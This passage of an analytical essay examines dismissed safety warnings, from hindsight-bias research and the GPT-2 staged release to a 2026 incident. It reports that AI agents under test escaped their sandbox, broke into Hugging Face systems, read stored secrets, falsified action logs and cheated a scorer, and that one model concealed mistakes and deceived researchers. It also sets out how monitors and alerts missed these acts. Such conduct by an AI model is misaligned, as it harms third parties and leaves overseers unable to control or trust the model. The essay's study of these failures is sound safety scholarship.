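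Checking a warning also takes time, and the harm may occur before the check is finished. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an analyst who must choose between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more, given how long a response would take. Applied to Pearl Harbor, the model gave fairly low probabilities to the possible attacks, but the consequences were so serious that the paper concludes such reasoning might have helped the decision-makers. Teams can limit the risk of waiting by pausing work during the check, as OpenAI now expects its teams to do when they cannot quickly rule out a serious alert.

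### Hindsight

Knowing what happened makes these probabilities look different to an accident investigator who tries to reconstruct them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his early research on this problem. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

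In the first, students read a roughly 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups each read an added sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups received a false ending. Students who weren't given an ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

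The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One such fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Some of this change could be reasonable, because an outcome can teach people something about its causes. The other two experiments addressed that objection by asking how people would answer without knowing the outcome. In the second, 80 students read an ending and were told to answer as if they had not. Their estimates for the stated outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not read an ending. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher. Telling people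 about the bias may not remove it either. According to *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff found in 1977 that the bias persisted even when he told people about it and instructed them to avoid it.

Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on hindsight bias, but the results vary. In FORRT's database of repeated studies, the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 work. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people misremembered their expectations as closer to what happened, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. The evidence therefore supports distorted memories and reconstructions better than a general rule that every outcome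 looks obvious afterwards.

For accident reports, hindsight bias matters most when a warning was weak. In Fischhoff's first experiment, people who learned an outcome judged it roughly twice as likely as people who hadn't. An investigator who made the same error would judge a 3.9% risk to be about 7%, which would cut the harm needed to justify stopping by about half. The investigator might then condemn a reasonable decision. Memos that mention the eventual cause will also seem more important than they did when they arrived among dozens about other dangers.

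People also judge decisions by their results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with 692 participants, who rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well. An inquiry could guard against this by giving some reviewers the evidence without telling them the outcome. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used a similar design, in which groups of doctors discussed versions of one case that ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident.

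Some dismissals are still mistakes. If a warning had strong evidence behind it at the time, a shift of ten percentage points in hindsight does not excuse dismissing it. Fischhoff wanted people to improve fallible systems as well as stop blaming those who had made errors within them.

### GPT-2 and the harm that did not appear

OpenAI once acted on its own warning, and the harm it feared did not appear. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which could write a page or more of coherent text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam, so it released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

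OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it monitored public forums and gave outside researchers access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the best GPT-2 samples. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. On the forums, OpenAI found talk of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no large-scale misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

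That admission supports the view that the warning was at least partly a false alarm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had complained in February that OpenAI published a list of possible dangers without rigorously assessing them. Withholding the model may also have prevented little. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students published a similar model.

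But the fact that little misuse was observed in those months is weak evidence that releasing everything in February would have been harmless. Before November, OpenAI mostly monitored smaller versions, and it conceded that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but that finding could not cover what people would do with the full model afterwards.

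The argument that the delay was a sensible precaution rests on what OpenAI knew in February. It could release a withheld model later, but it could not recall one that other people had copied. Releasing small versions first let OpenAI check for danger before releasing the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision at the time, arguing that developers had to consider the effects and misuse of what they released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 review, notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into a similar process.

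The precaution had drawbacks. Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model, which would have let more people check the danger without a public release. EFF's is the most persuasive criticism of how OpenAI handled the delay. A short delay with wide access for researchers would have been easier to justify than restricting the model for nine months while others built copies.

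The episode may also have made later warnings less credible. EFF noted that OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before researchers, and that one headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse." Oren Etzioni, who headed an institute that released its own model in stages, approved of the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. If people come to believe that developers raise the alarm over half of their sound models instead of a fifth, their estimate of the chance that an objection is right will fall from 3.9% to 1.6% (see the table), and they will stop acting on some warnings that deserve action.

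These critics did not show that anyone had ignored a later warning because of GPT-2, and in 2019 it was too early to know. The question has become more pressing since *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported such fears, citing more than two dozen sources. GPT-2 is a weak reason to discount them, because a mistaken forecast about who would misuse a text generator is poor evidence about whether a company can control a far more capable model.

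### Questions to ask of a dismissed warning

An investigator should first establish what people knew at the time. Documents written before the outcome are the best evidence, and they should include the warnings that did not come true. Without those, nobody can estimate how often the same people raised false alarms, or how hard it was to pick out the warning that did come true.

Who knew about a warning also matters. The engineers' warning never reached the officials with final authority over the Challenger launch, so those officials did not dismiss it, although they may share responsibility for a system that failed to deliver it.

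Finally, an investigator should ask how much work it would have taken to check the warning. The head of product could have asked an engineer to read the logs of three failed jobs before deciding on a two-week delay. If that would have taken an afternoon, skipping it was a mistake, whether or not any customer later lost a backup.

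## The warnings before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face. An agent is a model that does a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company or knew about the attack for more than a week. In late May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and a security tool had raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion.

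The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switches off some of the safeguards used in its products. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, sent three people to investigate the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not meant to provide. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's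 technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of them used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with more safeguards.

### Emails, alerts and a restart

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to judge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that testing needed to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

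Reporters saw the employees' messages, so there is good evidence that they raised the concern. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees themselves. If it is true, the warnings in the emails were dismissed, because they reached people who could have ordered more monitoring and did not.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for downloading software. By May 26, some had used the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, as well as several cases of forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

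On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service the day before the alert.

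Late on July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. After another alert on July 5, responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. On July 5 and 6, they closed the route they had found, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. They restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7.

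### Intrusion and discovery

By July 8, agents had found a different way onto the internet and set up a new message board. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

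At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the monitoring tool raised an alert about an attack on OpenAI itself, which led the company to discover its involvement in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

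Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, later told the Black Hat security conference that staff had not realized the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure (The Inquirer, 2026). The discovery was also partly luck, because OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if the agents had not gone on to attack its own systems.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, together with a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the post, the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had already said much the same in an X post that WIRED quotes: "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." WIRED asked why the employees who knew had not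 told him and other executives. A spokesperson replied that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

In the blog post, OpenAI contrasts what the leaders did not know with what the internal team had seen in late May. OpenAI mentions the June 27 alert neither there nor in the post's 16-item timeline, but only in the technical report. The alert makes the explanation harder to accept, because the company's own security responders had identified the message board by June 27, and the leaders of the security response still did not know about it eight days later.

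OpenAI's other explanation is that its protections did not cover these tests. It had left out the instructions and automatic reviewers that restrain its models when customers use them. It also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI was already using these monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents.

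A monitor that only watches and alerts staff would not have hidden the model's full ability, which was the good reason for switching off safeguards that make a model refuse or hold back. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analyzing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". The missing monitors were the kind of weakness the two employees had described in their emails.

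OpenAI concedes more in the blog post than in the technical report. In the report, the company writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the blog post it writes that they "should have". The blog post also lists weaknesses in escalation among the causes of the incident.

Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight". That may be fair for the May observation, because a few stray messages could have looked like a curiosity. It is less convincing for June 27, when responders already knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. They could have paused the run and restarted it later, with far less disruption than withdrawing a product. To judge the decision fully, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had received that spring and how many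 were harmless. OpenAI has not published those numbers in either document.

### Had the breaches become normal?

Part of the record fits the normalization of deviance. OpenAI had set a standard by setting up many of these runs without internet access. Agents broke that standard in May and June, and the tests continued. Judged by the dates alone, this resembles the history of the shuttle's O-rings, but over only a few weeks.

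The evidence of acceptance is much weaker. At NASA, largely the same people reviewed the O-rings after each flight and recorded why they considered the damage tolerable. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the activity in May, on-call staff handled the June alert, and leaders who did not know about the message board oversaw the July repair. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that one group used another's decision as a precedent. Responders took the service offline on July 5, the same day they found the administrator-level compromise.

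Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. The company gave this account a day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff who had come to regard such escapes as normal would have had little reason to pause the model.

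Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) conclude in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, that normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis" in this case. They argue that one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance, and that the known history of decisions is too short to test the idea. Their caution is justified, although the episode did include more than one decision to carry on. More importantly, OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind those decisions. If the on-call staff wrote on June 27 that agents often misused the service and that it had always been harmless, their note would be strong evidence of normalization. If they had never seen such misuse before and misjudged it, the theory would not apply.

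OpenAI's staff could plausibly have come to see cheating by models as normal. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem that occurs in all current leading language models, and says that most of it involves simple shortcuts such as finding answers on public websites. People who see harmless cheating every week may be slow to recognize a dangerous form of it. But this is a guess about what the staff thought, and neither of OpenAI's documents confirms it.

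Lemieux and Abouzeid see a closer match with Turner's incubation period, which they date from the first message in May to the outage in July, about seven weeks. The match is good until June 27 but weaker afterward, because some staff had by then recognized the warning sign and decided it did not require stopping the test.

### Information that did not travel

OpenAI's explanation resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. The team that noticed the messages in May was apparently separate from the security leaders who needed to know about them. The company also concedes that such behavior by agents does not fit neatly into either of its incident categories, safety and security. Staff may therefore have been unsure whom to tell.

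This is the best available explanation for the restart on July 7. The responders had found and closed one route that the agents used. That was a sensible repair if the problem was a single software flaw, but inadequate if hundreds of agents were searching for flaws and sharing what they found, because they would soon find another. Someone who knew about the message board would have had more reason to suspect this.

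However, poor communication cannot explain everything. The on-call staff had the crucial information on June 27 and still let the run continue. The executives who answered the emails had been told directly that monitoring was weak. On July 5, the responders knew that the service had been compromised at administrator level, yet they restarted the tests two days later without adding the monitors.

The explanation also suits OpenAI, since it attributes the failure to poor communication between teams rather than to anyone's decision, though it could still be true. Stuckey made his statement publicly and under his own name, and former colleagues could contradict it. But little outside evidence supports it, and WIRED could not establish why the information went no further.

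### A trade of safety for schedule

The emails are the main evidence that executives chose speed over safety. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of OpenAI, blames a bad choice by a greedy company and calls for new management. He compares the case to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that Ford was accused of selling despite knowing that its fuel tank could catch fire in a crash.

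Employees and independent security researchers told the Times that the exchange was part of a pattern in which OpenAI did not prioritize security. The researchers had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, and they said the company at first disregarded their reports. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes the reply from OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acts promptly on flaws that researchers report. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

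The executives reportedly answered a concern about monitoring by citing the release date, which is direct evidence of production pressure. Executives could also save a good deal of computing power by going without monitoring.

It is harder to show that the executives knew how much danger they were accepting. As the Times described them, the emails warned of weak monitoring but did not predict that agents would attack another company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had underestimated its models' hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If he is right, the executives made a careless trade rather than the calculated one the Pinto comparison implies. But the employees had warned that weak monitoring left OpenAI unable to gauge how advanced its models were, so underestimating the models is a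 poor excuse for dismissing that warning.

The release schedule is also an incomplete explanation because the model that did most of the damage was not for sale. OpenAI may have been hurrying to test other models in the same environment, or the pressure may have come from research deadlines. Employees told the Times that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, but this does not establish that either of them answered the emails or knew of the June alert.

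Production pressure therefore explains the dismissal of the emails fairly well, and poor communication helps explain the restart. Neither explains the June 27 advice well without some record of why the staff gave it.

### Would the monitors have raised the alarm?

OpenAI writes that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that the company already had most of the solution and only needed to turn it on.

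The finding is plausible because the agents were often frank in their written reasoning. One described what it saw on the message board as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join. Wijk and colleagues found that many others recognized the attack as unethical or outside their task and took part anyway. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. But the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that could read it would have had plenty of evidence of misconduct.

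But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors. While reviewing old training and test runs, it used what it had learned to raise their recall, the share of bad behavior they catch, for the types of behavior that had occurred. Testing the improved monitors on the same incident is like giving students an exam after showing them the questions. A fairer test would run the July 7 version on this incident, or the new version on an incident its designers had not studied. OpenAI reports neither, so its finding shows how the improved monitors handle a familiar attack, but not how the older ones would have performed.

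Another case suggests that the older monitoring could be slow. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model wrote notes telling their later selves to conceal mistakes. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a monitor that covered 20% of the samples caught this six weeks later.

OpenAI also does not give a false alarm rate for its finding. It launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If it ran 30,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have about 30 false alerts to examine, which they might manage. At one in a hundred, they would have about 300 and could easily miss the alert that mattered.

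An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI received one on June 27, 14 days before the breach, but the on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to its own account, cited by Lemieux and Abouzeid, its security software connected the first signs of the attack but did not rate them serious enough to summon the on-call team.

### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. During its pause in reinforcement learning, it moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August, it was still testing its safeguards on smaller runs before going ahead with the largest one. OpenAI says the changes were expensive and delayed its research. It was responding to both the incident and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, so the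 pause doesn't show how seriously it took the incident itself.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

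The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue, which they could not have done, because their investigation had confirmed that the activity was real. On July 19, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets.

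Both examples assume that OpenAI would have put the alert in the most severe class and responders would have known which test to pause. The June 27 alert came from an ordinary network-security tool and may have looked minor. Much therefore depends on how the company defines severity, and in August it was still writing those definitions. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

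These changes deal well with the failures of late May, June 27 and July 7, but less well with the two employees' emails. The rule applies when a monitor detects something, whereas the employees were complaining that OpenAI was not monitoring enough. An executive can still reject such a complaint because a release is due, and no deadline forces a pause while somebody checks whether the employees are right.

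### The limits of the outside inquiry

The METR and Redwood inquiry focused mainly on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, and why. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. The inquiry's terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation process and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

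OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings about the agents are therefore fairly strong evidence, but they did not investigate who had known about the message board in May, why the on-call staff let the June test continue, or whether the monitors would have worked. Korbak, Wang and Balesni recount in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI later dismissed an employee who had worked with the investigators.

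State officials may be able to learn more about the decisions made inside OpenAI. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked the company to preserve evidence about the incident. Alabama's attorney general has also issued a subpoena, which could produce the emails and the responders' notes from June 27.

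## Staff warnings and release deadlines

The two OpenAI employees who complained to executives about weak monitoring could instead have kept quiet or resigned. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, analyzes how people choose between such responses when an organization they belong to gets worse. "Exit" means leaving, and "voice" means trying to change the organization from within, for example by complaining. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

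### Why people speak up, stay silent or leave

According to Hirschman, a complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave and the organization would miss them. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Such an exit led to Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 after leaving over concerns that OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Their departure ended their influence inside OpenAI and added a competitor to the race that now pressures both companies' schedules.

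Staff often object internally before they resign. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. By August, at least eight more safety researchers had left, according to their former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo (Fortune, 2024). Whatever their reasons, these departures left OpenAI with fewer people to object to the next release.

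Some public resignations raise concerns other than dangerous products. In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tech Brew (2026) describes two of them. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

Concerns that employees keep to themselves are harder to study than those they raise, because they leave no record. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries. Most had at some point kept a concern from their supervisor. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers and damaging their working relationships as a result.

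For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, on five continents and in many kinds of organization, and asked them to describe their concerns in their own terms. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. Many of the engineers easily recognized a problem but could not get it resolved, because their position was insecure or their employer had no incentive to change. Even relatively powerful engineers often failed. The paper concludes that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough, and that they need collective power to act on them. The participants may have been unusually concerned about ethics, so the study is good evidence of why such failures happen but not of how common they are.

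Suppose an engineer thinks an objection has a 5% chance of stopping a release that would do $2 million of damage to customers. Objecting would save customers $100,000 on average. If it would cost the engineer a $20,000 bonus, objecting is still clearly worthwhile overall, but the engineer bears the whole cost and receives none of the benefit. Employees who object together each risk less, because a company can hardly punish hundreds of its own staff. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues.

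### Four releases that went ahead

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, three months after its managers had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT's success. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, most of them anonymous. One tester had found that Bard's instructions for landing a plane would cause a crash, and another had found that its scuba diving advice could kill. In February, an employee wrote to a large internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

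Members of Google's AI governance team said in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Bard made many factual errors in use, but nobody has publicly traced a plane crash or a diving accident to it.

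Microsoft moved faster than Google, opening a chatbot in its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology on February 7, 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. The Wall Street Journal's *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom* (2023) reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the release without more training. Within ten days, the chatbot had threatened users and told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. It said that long sessions could confuse the model and that the company needed real users to find such problems. That is a weak defense of the decision to release the chatbot, because employees could have held long conversations with it before launch.

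In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (2024) relied on anonymous people who knew the process. They said staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In August, it published an assessment that rated the model's overall risk as "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release.

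That rating suggests the decision was within the rules, but it doesn't resolve the complaint. If a company sets the launch date and plans the party before testing ends, a worrying result in the last days has to be strong enough to cancel both. The schedule can shift the burden of proof onto the testers even if nobody intends it.

xAI's case involved pressure to attract users rather than a known deadline. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. In February 2026, the Washington Post reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could be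 used to make illegal sexual images. That claim, too, rests on anonymous sources.

Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok and that it produced images only when users asked. In January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers and later blocked users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. If the Post's sources are right, this is the clearest mistake of the four. Staff had warned of the harm that occurred, the people harmed had never used the product, and xAI was able to impose the restrictions within weeks once regulators were asking questions.

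The evidence about Bard is the strongest because reporters saw documents written before the launch. For the other three cases, the public evidence is mainly the recollections of people who were unhappy with the decision. Employees have little reason to contact a reporter when a manager listens to a warning, so those cases are less likely to become public.

### A release that OpenAI canceled

In September 2026, OpenAI acted on a warning from its researchers, scrapping its plan to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October after they raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, a head of safety at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed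 apps*, adds that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

The cancellation suggests that OpenAI does not always put its schedule first. It had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra early that month and two others only a week before the news. But the researchers had advantages the earlier objectors lacked. The formal tests supported them, so they did not have to argue against a good score. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion only two months earlier, so another dangerous model would have been especially embarrassing. It also already had a new flagship on sale, which probably made it easier to hold back the next one.

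### The departures and dismissals of fall 2026

Within days, OpenAI was in a public dispute with some of its safety staff. On October 3, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson objected to OpenAI's basic method of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response, which the company calls "iterative deployment". He called it trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one human mistake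 from causing a disaster. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

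Robinson's argument is sound where failures are large or hard to reverse. Microsoft could repair Bing in days by limiting conversation length, so trial and error was at least workable there. But agents that break into another company's servers do damage before anyone can correct them, and the victims never agreed to the trial. The comparison with nuclear plants is less exact, because engineers know in detail how a reactor can fail, while AI developers are still discovering how their models fail, sometimes only in use. Even without that knowledge, developers could copy the backups and the slower planning.

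OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on October 1. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) recounts that the company first told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

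The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain them further, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

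Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because neither side has published the messages at issue. A company may have good reasons to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in, and employees who want to improve safety can still break a confidentiality rule. But the three say they followed the working norms of the time. If they broke a clear written rule, OpenAI could describe it without revealing the information, but it has not done so.

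Korbak and colleagues write that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who cannot tell which conversations are safe may avoid all of them. The letter contains no evidence that anyone has withheld a warning since, and such evidence would be hard to find.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would abandon a recent safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied that it would. In their letter, the researchers urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside it. OpenAI announced the first agreements to allow this the following month.

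### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills's sources said these models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

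All of these sources are anonymous. More than two dozen is a large number for a news story, but it does not establish what share of the two companies' staff agrees with them. The story also does not describe a specific warning that an executive received and rejected before a release. It is evidence of widespread worry and of warnings that executives may yet dismiss.

The companies did not deny the danger. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. It also objected to a proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face intrusion supports Anthropic on this point, since most of the agents involved used a model that OpenAI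 never meant to release.

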